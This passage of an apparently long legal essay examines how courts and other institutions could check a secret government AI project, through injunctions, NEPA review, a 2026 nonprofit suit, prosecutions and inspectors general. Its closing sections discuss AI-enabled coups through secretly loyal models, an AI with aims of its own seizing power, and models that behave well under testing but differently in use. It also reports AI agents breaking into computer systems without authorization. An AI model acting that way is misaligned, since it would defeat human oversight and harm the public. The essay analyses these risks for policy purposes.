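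He would have a judge examine how far to trust the safety assessment, rather than settle the physics. The judge would consider whether its authors had something to gain, whether they hurried, how new the theory was, how many steps the argument needed, how good the data were, and how well similar assurances had held up before. For a training run, a judge could ask whether the people who approved the safety tests also had to meet the launch date, and whether they chose the passing score before or after seeing the results. The judge could also compare the staff's predictions about earlier models with what those models did.

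### The case for leaving it to the scientists

In the litigation over atmospheric nuclear tests, the Ninth Circuit wrote that a court would be "ill-equipped" to evaluate officials' safety judgments, and that trying to do so would hamper future weapons tests. The Supreme Court similarly held in a 1983 case about nuclear waste that judges should generally defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

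Courts must also decide which fears deserve a hearing. In the Geneva case, the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) filed a brief for several nuclear physicists, including two Nobel laureates, that called the plaintiffs' claim purely speculative and not credible. Sheldon Glashow, a physicist who took part in the case, had earlier written that the strangelet question was fair to raise, and had then accepted the published answers. So the scientists had debated the matter without a judge. If imagining any three disasters were enough to get a trial, opponents could delay almost any new experiment.

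Delay can also cause harm. A probe that misses its launch window may have to wait a long time for the planets to line up again. A paused AI project could lose its lead over a rival state, and idle computers cost money. If the model would have helped doctors or strengthened computer security, the public would wait longer for those benefits.

These are good reasons for a judge not to decide whether a frontier model is safe enough to train. They are less persuasive against Johnson's more modest inquiry, since judges often decide whether an expert is biased or has skipped a step. But his list would raise doubts about nearly all frontier research, which always relies on new theory and on experts who care about the outcome. The list helps a court judge how much confidence an assessment deserves, but not how dangerous the experiment is. In most cases, a court would therefore be sensible to order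 a new independent assessment and pause the training run for a limited time.

### Environmental review

A court can order a halt to a government experiment under the National Environmental Policy Act. If a major federal project may significantly affect the environment, the agency has to publish an environmental impact statement describing the likely harm and the alternatives. An agency that is unsure whether it needs one can do a shorter assessment first.

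Two suits from the 1980s succeeded, unlike the collider and probe suits. The National Institutes of Health had approved an experiment in which University of California scientists would spray potato plants with genetically modified bacteria to protect them from frost. In 1985 an appeals court upheld an order stopping the experiment because the agency had not properly considered whether the bacteria might spread. The same year a judge stopped the Army from building a laboratory in Utah for tests with airborne biological agents, again because the Army's assessment was inadequate. Neither court found the work too dangerous to do, and the scientists sprayed their potatoes in 1987.

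The resident would have the best chance of standing if he lived near the data center and could complain about its noise, water use or generator fumes. Those harms might even let him raise the larger danger. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, people living near planned nuclear reactors challenged a law limiting liability for nuclear accidents. The Court gave them standing because the plants would heat nearby lakes, even though the law they challenged was about accidents, but they lost on the merits.

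He would still have to persuade a judge that NEPA covers the danger he fears. The law concerns the physical environment, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that regulators did not have to study the anxiety that reopening the Three Mile Island nuclear plant might cause. A model that escaped and shut down a chemical plant's safety systems could damage the environment, but the government would answer that the chain of events leading to that damage is too long. If the judge agreed, the department might have to study its computers' electricity use in great detail but could say almost nothing about the risk of losing control of the model.

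*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) made these suits harder to win. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railroad to carry crude oil from a remote part of Utah, after a study of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court faulted the study for covering too little of the drilling and refining that the railroad would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that judges owe agencies substantial deference on what to study and in how much detail, and that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects. A judge need not block a project over a flawed study unless a better study might have changed the agency's decision.

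The Energy Department could use that ruling to study only the training run, arguing that the Pentagon's later use of the model is a separate project. It could not so easily exclude an escape during training, because that would be a direct effect of the run. A resident would have a stronger case arguing that the department ignored this danger than arguing that its analysis was too optimistic.

Secrecy can defeat even a good claim. In the late 1970s the Navy built 48 earth-covered bunkers in Hawaii that could hold nuclear weapons. For security reasons it would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store any there. Opponents sued for an environmental impact statement, and an appeals court ordered the Navy to write one about hypothetical weapons. The Supreme Court reversed in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). It held that if the Navy planned to store nuclear weapons at the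 site, it had to study the risks for internal use, but it did not have to publish the study or admit that it existed. Courts therefore could not find out whether the Navy had obeyed NEPA.

### What a plaintiff must show to get an injunction

The AI's training might finish before a trial, so the resident would ask for a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is pending. The leading case is *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The Navy was using powerful sonar off southern California to train crews to find quiet submarines, and environmental groups argued that the sonar injured whales. The Navy had done a short environmental assessment but no full impact statement. A trial judge let the exercises continue on conditions that included shutting off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards.

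The Supreme Court lifted the two conditions that the Navy had challenged. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that anyone who wants a preliminary injunction must show four things:

1. She is likely to win the case.
2. She is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
3. The balance of hardships favors her.
4. The injunction is in the public interest.

Roberts held that the lower courts were wrong to accept a mere possibility of irreparable harm. He also held that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any harm to the whales, relying heavily on sworn statements from senior officers. The Court did not decide whether the Navy had violated NEPA.

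Human extinction would be irreparable, but the resident would have difficulty showing that it is "likely", as *Winter* requires. Johnson calculates that a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everybody is equivalent to more than 700,000 certain deaths. *Winter* does not plainly allow a court to multiply the size of a harm by its probability in this way. If the court read *Winter* literally, it would deny an injunction to someone who proved a one percent chance of human extinction but grant one to someone who proved that a bulldozer would probably destroy a rare meadow.

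Some older cases were more flexible. In 1946 an appeals court stopped a coal company from removing the underground pillars that supported the land beneath a railroad. The judges accepted that a derailment was unlikely, but thought the possible loss of life too serious to risk. The resident would rely on that case and on Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent in *Winter*, where she argued that courts had long accepted a lower likelihood of harm when the rest of the case was stronger. He could also quote Roberts's observation, in the majority opinion, that the Navy had used sonar in those waters for 40 years and was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment". Training an unusually powerful model might be such an activity.

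The government would still have a strong public-interest argument if officials swore that a pause would let a rival catch up. The resident could improve his chances by asking for less, such as an order to keep the model off the internet until an independent party had tested it. That would burden the government much less than an order to stop training.

### The nonprofits' suit against five AI companies

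On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco Superior Court, asking the court to freeze the development of frontier AI. None of the defendants is a government body, so sovereign immunity is not an issue.

The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful or unfair business practices. They claim that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the suit challenges five practices, including developing AI more intelligent than people and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The groups want a judge to bar the companies from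 developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from conducting or directing research into such systems by itself, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

Plaintiffs suing over AI have better evidence of danger than Wagner did. Most physicists thought the colliders were safe, while the AI companies' own leaders have warned of catastrophe. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as estimating about a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. It describes harm that has already happened, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents and another agent's unauthorized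 access to an Australian government health database.

California's rules on who may sue are also looser than the federal rules. A private plaintiff under this statute must have lost money or property, and the groups claim they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association whose staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. In federal court the groups would probably fail, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organization cannot create standing by spending money to oppose something.

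The relief the plaintiffs want is the weakest part of their case. A judge would have to define a "more capable" system and then supervise research at five of the world's largest AI developers. The companies will probably argue that such a large decision belongs to the legislature, which in 2025 required frontier developers to publish safety plans but did not forbid them to train new models. An order limited to agents that can access other people's computers without permission would be easier to defend. As of November 13, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling and no response from any defendant.

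### The same work as a secret federal project

If the Energy Department did this work in secret with its own staff, the claim under California law would fail almost immediately. California courts have held that the Unfair Competition Law does not apply to public bodies, and a state cannot regulate federal operations unless Congress clearly permits it. The APA's waiver would remove the department's immunity from a request for an injunction, but it would not subject the department to California's business law.

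The groups would do somewhat better if a company did the work under federal orders, because they could still sue the company. The company could move the case to federal court under a statute that protects people acting for federal officers. If the federal judge found that the groups lacked standing, the judge would normally have to send the case back to state court in California rather than dismiss it. The company would then argue that a state judge cannot forbid what the federal government has lawfully ordered, and it would probably win unless the order was invalid. The DPA's liability shield would help the company less, because it mainly covers damages and the groups are not seeking any.

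An APA claim against the department could survive in principle, but the groups would need to identify a final decision and a law it violated, and most of the practices they complain of break no federal statute. A NEPA claim would face the obstacle in *Weinberger* that the department might have a legal duty to study the danger, but no judge could check whether it had. If the department admitted to building a large data center and concealed only its purpose, neighbors could still demand a study of the power lines and cooling water.

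The groups would also lose much of their evidence. Company executives discuss the dangers of AI in interviews and must warn investors about serious risks, while officials on a classified project would do neither. The incidents in the complaint became public because outsiders noticed them or companies disclosed them. The government could easily invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold any internal warnings.

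The claim most likely to survive is that the department skipped a safety test that Congress had required, since a judge could rule on that without deciding how dangerous the model was. The resident would probably learn of the breach only from a leak, which would have to come before the run ended for a judge to stop it. After that, he would have to ask for an order limiting what the department did with the finished model.

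## Checks outside the civil suit, and whether the government obeys

Prosecutors, prisoners, members of Congress and internal watchdogs can act against a government AI project without bringing an ordinary civil suit. Some can do so without a plaintiff who can prove an injury, but the executive branch can stop several of them.

| Check | Who can start it | Effect of secrecy | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
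| Federal prosecution | the Justice Department | a trial can usually go ahead | the Attorney General, or the President by a pardon |
| State prosecution | a state or county prosecutor | most of the evidence is in federal hands | a federal judge who finds the official immune |
| Habeas corpus | a prisoner, or someone acting for him | judges can hear secret evidence | Congress, by suspending it |
| Refusing money | a majority in either house | most members may not know what they are funding | members who vote for the money |
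| Impeachment | a majority of the House | members first have to learn what happened | just over a third of the Senate |
| Inspector general | the inspector, often after a complaint | inspectors can hold clearances | some agency heads, or the President by firing the inspector |

### Prosecuting officials

The Justice Department decides whether to bring a federal prosecution. A private person cannot start one, and a judge cannot order one. Congress has made it a crime for officials to carry out electronic surveillance that no statute allows, so the woman who thinks the model is watching her could report the officials she suspects. But those officials and the prosecutors would both answer to the President.

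Secrecy is less of an obstacle in a criminal case than in a civil suit. Defendants who knew secrets used to threaten to reveal them at trial, hoping the government would drop the charges. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 makes a defendant say before trial which secrets he expects to disclose. The judge then decides, usually in a closed hearing, which of them the defendant may use. The government can offer a summary instead, or admit the facts that the secret would prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to defend himself. If no substitute is good enough and the Attorney General still refuses disclosure, the judge normally dismisses the charge.

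The Attorney General can therefore end a case against a colleague, as happened after the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s. Officials had secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the money to supply rebels in Nicaragua, although Congress had cut off military aid to them. An independent prosecutor charged Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica, with lying about his part in it. The judge ruled that Fernandez needed certain secrets for his defense, and dismissed the case in 1989 after the Attorney General refused to release them. Three years later, President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other people involved, including a former Defense Secretary who was about to go on trial. Although a President can't pardon a crime in advance, he can hint that he will pardon it later.

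The President has more protection. *Trump v. United States* (2024) arose from charges over Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, held that a President has absolute immunity when he uses powers that belong to him alone, such as pardoning people or directing federal prosecutors. For his other official acts, prosecutors must show at least that a charge would not threaten the functions of the executive branch. He has no immunity for private acts, and judges may not consider his motives when deciding which acts are official.

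Starting an AI project in the Energy Department would be an official act, but probably not an exercise of the President's exclusive powers, since Congress can regulate energy research. A prosecution might therefore succeed if the President knowingly ordered the project to commit a crime. But if he told the Justice Department to prosecute people a model had flagged as disloyal, he would have absolute immunity. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling would protect a President who ordered Navy commandos to assassinate a rival. Roberts accused the dissenters of fearmongering but did not explain why she was wrong.

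The immunity does not cover the President's subordinates, and a presidential pardon does not cover state crimes. A state prosecutor could therefore charge a federal official, who would probably move the case to federal court. The official is immune if federal law authorized his actions and he did no more than was necessary and proper. The Supreme Court used this rule in 1890 to free a deputy marshal who had killed a man while guarding a justice. In 2001 an appeals court ruled 6–5 that Idaho could try an FBI sniper who had shot an unarmed woman during a siege, but a new county prosecutor dropped the case.

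A state prosecutor would have great trouble proving a crime by a secret AI project. Federal agencies can forbid their employees to testify, and state judges generally cannot enforce a subpoena against them. Congress wrote the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 for federal prosecutions, so a state prosecutor might also face the state secrets privilege.

### Habeas corpus

Habeas corpus lets a prisoner make his jailer justify the detention to a judge. It does not depend on the waivers of sovereign immunity that other plaintiffs need, and the Constitution allows its suspension only during a rebellion or invasion. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Supreme Court held that foreigners held at Guantanamo could use it.

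Judges in the Guantanamo cases considered secret evidence that lawyers with clearances could read but often could not discuss with their clients. In 2011 an appeals court told judges to presume that an intelligence report accurately recorded what a source had said, but not that what the source said was true. If an AI model wrote the report, a prisoner could argue that the presumption should not apply, because it rests on trust in how officials do their work.

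Habeas corpus does not help the resident, the injured man, the watched woman or the former owner, because the government has not detained any of them. It could help a researcher whom the military detained for trying to leave the project, or someone whom officials jailed because a model classified him as dangerous. The judge could order the detainee's release but would have no reason to order any change to the model.

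### Money, briefings and impeachment

The executive may spend only what Congress has appropriated. The President cannot veto Congress's refusal to fund a project, though he can veto a law that forbids the project.

In 2002 the Pentagon was developing Total Information Awareness, a set of tools for finding terrorists by searching huge collections of personal records. After a public outcry, Congress restricted the program in early 2003 and cut off most of its money that September. But Congress made an exception for some foreign intelligence tools and put the details in a classified annex. Journalists later reported that several of the projects had continued under other names at the National Security Agency.

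Opponents could organize against Total Information Awareness because they knew about it. The NSA's bulk collection of phone records remained secret for years, even though intelligence committee members had been briefed. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government was interpreting the law, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after a leak revealed it. The statute the government relied on had just expired, and Congress revived it without that power. An expiry date on any law authorizing an AI project would give Congress the same leverage.

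For the most sensitive covert operations, the President can limit the first briefings to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in both houses and the senior members of the intelligence committees. The Defense Secretary can similarly restrict what Congress hears about some military programs. After a 2003 briefing on secret surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller complained in a handwritten letter to the Vice President that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult anyone who was. Ashley Deeks has the same worry about those who oversee secret AI.

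A member of Congress who learns of something alarming has one way to disclose it, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting, though his colleagues could still have punished him.

Committees can also issue subpoenas, but they usually depend on prosecutors or courts to enforce them. The Justice Department seldom prosecutes an official who defied Congress on the President's instructions, and civil suits are slow. The House subpoenaed President Trump's former White House counsel in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021.

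Officials can also look for money that Congress hasn't appropriated, as they did in the Iran-Contra affair. A nationalized lab could earn a lot by selling access to its models. Federal law normally requires officials to pay such income into the Treasury, but Congress sometimes lets a government corporation keep its revenue. If Congress did that for an AI lab, it would give up much of its control over the lab.

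Impeachment does not depend on the Justice Department, and neither a pardon nor a court can undo a conviction. But conviction requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which has never convicted a President.

### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

Most large agencies have an inspector general, a watchdog who can read secret files and report to Congress. The Defense Secretary can stop an inquiry on national security grounds but has to tell Congress.

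An intelligence employee can lawfully report a serious problem by filing a classified complaint with an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the agency head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. Otherwise the employee may go to the committees, but must first tell the inspector general and follow the agency head's security instructions.

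The procedure worked in 2019, after some resistance. A complaint alleged that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found it credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, withheld it from Congress until its existence became public. The House impeached Trump, the Senate acquitted him, and Trump then fired the inspector general.

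In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the eight who had sued because Trump could give notice and fire them again. Inspectors who find a problem with an AI project now have more reason to fear for their jobs.

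Whistleblowers take a risk too. The law forbids reprisals, but intelligence employees generally have to challenge them through internal procedures rather than a lawsuit, and judges rarely review the loss of a security clearance. California protects some employees of frontier labs who report catastrophic dangers, but they would probably lose that protection if the federal government took over their lab and made them federal employees.

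### What an order can cover, and how judges enforce it

If a case ends in a court order, the judge can enforce it through contempt. Civil contempt pressures someone to obey, for instance with daily fines, while criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. A judge can appoint a private lawyer to prosecute criminal contempt if the Justice Department refuses, but the President can pardon the offender. The marshals who would make an arrest work for the Justice Department.

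Appeals can delay contempt proceedings. In April 2025 Judge Boasberg found probable cause that officials had committed criminal contempt by ignoring his order on the deportation flights to El Salvador. Appeals judges halted his inquiry twice that year.

Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), injunctions have also protected fewer people. Several district judges had blocked the President's order on birthright citizenship nationwide. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that judges probably have no power to issue an injunction broader than the plaintiffs need. It left open class actions and courts' separate power under the APA to set aside an agency's action.

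If the watched woman won, the judge's order might therefore protect only her messages, and the government could keep searching everyone else's. Other people could bring a class action, but they would have trouble showing whom the secret program affects. *CASA* matters less to the resident, because halting a training run for him would halt it for everyone.

### How often the government has disobeyed

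The best recent evidence on whether the government obeys court orders comes from habeas cases brought by detained immigrants. *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders* (Pompilio and Wittes, April 2026) lists cases in which a judge had found a violation since January 2025. Pompilio and Wittes used Claude to write programs that searched court dockets, and people then checked each case. Almost two thirds of the cases were in Minnesota, where immigration agents had carried out a large operation.

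The violations varied greatly in seriousness. In 143 cases the government missed a filing deadline, sometimes by only an hour. In 110 it did not release a detainee when ordered, and in eight it deported someone despite an order not to. In one case agents were guarding a man with skull fractures in a Minnesota hospital. A judge ordered his release and told the government to confirm the release within three days. It responded only two days after that deadline, when the judge threatened a contempt hearing.

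Pompilio and Wittes found that such threats worked in almost all the cases, usually without a finding of contempt. But the judges seldom identified the people responsible, let alone punished them. Fleisher (2026), in *Is ICE Defying Court Orders?*, had also concluded in February that the threats appeared to be working. But later that year, according to Law&amp;Crime's *'Systemic pattern of noncompliance'*, a federal judge in Nevada found "open defiance" of numerous orders.

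Pompilio and Wittes (2026) wrote in *But Wait! There's More!* that their count of 300 needed updating the day after they published it. By June, Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2026) listed at least 740 cases. Detainees filed more than 97,000 petitions between January 2025 and late November 2026, according to Vladeck's *The Attorney General Jumps the Shark (Again)* (2026). The known violations would be under one percent of that number, but the true rate of disobedience must be higher, because judges did not issue an order in every case and nobody has found every violation.

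A detainee's lawyer can usually tell whether the government has released her client, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it has stopped a secret training run. Getting the government to obey may therefore be harder with AI than in the habeas cases.

Just Security also lists 34 cases outside the habeas wave, up to mid-March 2026, in which judges either formally found that the government had disobeyed court orders or raised concerns that it had. In one, a judge found that the federal disaster agency had covertly continued a funding freeze under another name. The Energy Department could similarly stop its "training run" and continue the same work as "evaluation". A careful judge would define the prohibited work by what the computers were doing, and send an inspector with a security clearance to check.

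Courts normally presume that officials have acted properly and told the truth. Just Security counts 90 cases in which judges distrusted the government's statements, and quotes one judge who suggested that the President "may have forfeited" the presumption. A judge who distrusts officials can demand documents and testimony, but may get little from a secret project.

### When AI replaces the officials

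The law also depends on officials who refuse to take part in illegal acts. In March 2004 the acting Attorney General, James Comey, refused to certify part of a secret surveillance program as lawful. President George W. Bush went ahead without him, then changed the program when Comey and other senior officials prepared to resign. No court had ordered the change, and the public didn't know the program existed.

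AI could weaken this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that anyone seizing power illegally has always needed soldiers to use force and officials to keep the government running, and that the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. If AI systems can do those jobs, a small group might not need their cooperation.

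They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside a lab could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and the army or other agencies might then adopt it without knowing. Or a small group could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Nationalization could increase all three dangers if it put the strongest models in one secret project under one chain of command. But a private lab's executives could also try to seize power, and government supervision might stop them.

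Davidson and his coauthors want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, and independent auditors to check the models for secret loyalties. They would also give several institutions access to the most capable systems, so that nobody has a monopoly.

One objection is that nearly everybody would lose from such a coup, including most officials and rival companies, so they would have strong reason to stop it early. But they might not see it coming if AI improves very quickly or the project is secret. Another objection is that the coup would depend on machines to supply the physical force. Armies still consist overwhelmingly of people, so an attempt today would need many soldiers to cooperate.

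Readers have also debated how the danger relates to the fear that AI will take power for itself. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that the plotters would have to trust the AI while it took over, and would not have people in place to restrain it. That would give a model with aims of its own an unusually good opportunity to seize power.

AI could weaken courts long before anyone attempts a coup. Suppose a judge orders the Energy Department to stop using a model to search people's messages, and the Secretary decides to ignore her. Today he needs analysts and engineers to keep the searches going, and some of them may refuse or tell Congress. If AI agents do that work and follow only his instructions, he can continue without anyone else having to decide whether to break the law.

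### Building AI agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law require AI agents to refuse illegal orders, above all in government. It calls an agent that breaks the law whenever this serves its boss an "AI henchman". Human officials may hesitate to carry out an illegal order because they could go to prison, but an AI agent has no such fear. Law professor Jack Goldsmith, quoted in the paper, calls the threat of prison "a very powerful check".

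One of their examples shows how victims could also lose a remedy. A prison warden forges a doctor's note to punish an inmate by withholding his medicine, which permanently damages the inmate's eyesight. The state has immunity, but the inmate can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing on its own, the inmate would get nothing. The statute allows suits only against a "person", and the medical staff would not be liable because the system deceived them.

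O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the government test an AI agent before giving it a sensitive job, and deploy it only if it reliably follows the law. They do not expect it to obey every rule perfectly. They care most about central parts of constitutional and criminal law, and say they have not settled which other laws to include.

More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), few of them disputed that the threat of liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. But they raised several problems with the proposed solution. People dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Developers would have to decide whether an agent follows the literal words of a statute or its purpose. The agent would also have to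 refuse often enough to protect people, but not so often that it becomes useless.

The hardest question is whose reading of the law the agent should follow. The President can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, and in February 2025 he ordered its employees not to advance legal positions that contradict his or the Attorney General's. An agent that accepted every such interpretation would rarely refuse him anything. If the agent relied on its own reading instead, a machine would be overruling an elected President on what the law means.

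O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting the agent predict what a court would decide. They concede that many questions about executive power never reach a court. A secret AI project would raise many of those questions, because immunity, standing rules and the state secrets privilege keep judges from answering them. Following the courts would also give individual judges great power if one ruling changed how every agent behaved. The article suggests sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

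The tests might also be unreliable. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether aligning AI with the law is technically feasible, as well as the proposal's legal basis. A model may behave well because it recognizes a test, then act differently in use. Even if a model does refuse illegal orders, a government that holds its weights can retrain it. Someone with a security clearance but outside the chain of command would therefore have to check the version in use.

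A more limited version would avoid some of these problems. Congress could require government agents to stop a particular activity when a court orders it, once they have confirmed that the order is genuine and still in force. The agents would not have to form their own view of the Constitution. Some orders would still be ambiguous. A forged order could also shut down something important, so the system would need a secure way to receive orders from the courts.

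A lab that built in such refusals without a statute requiring them could run into the problem Anthropic had. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" in principle allows a model that refuses only unlawful ones. But after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon could still call such a model a security risk because it might misjudge the law. The lab could answer that charge much better if a statute required the refusals.
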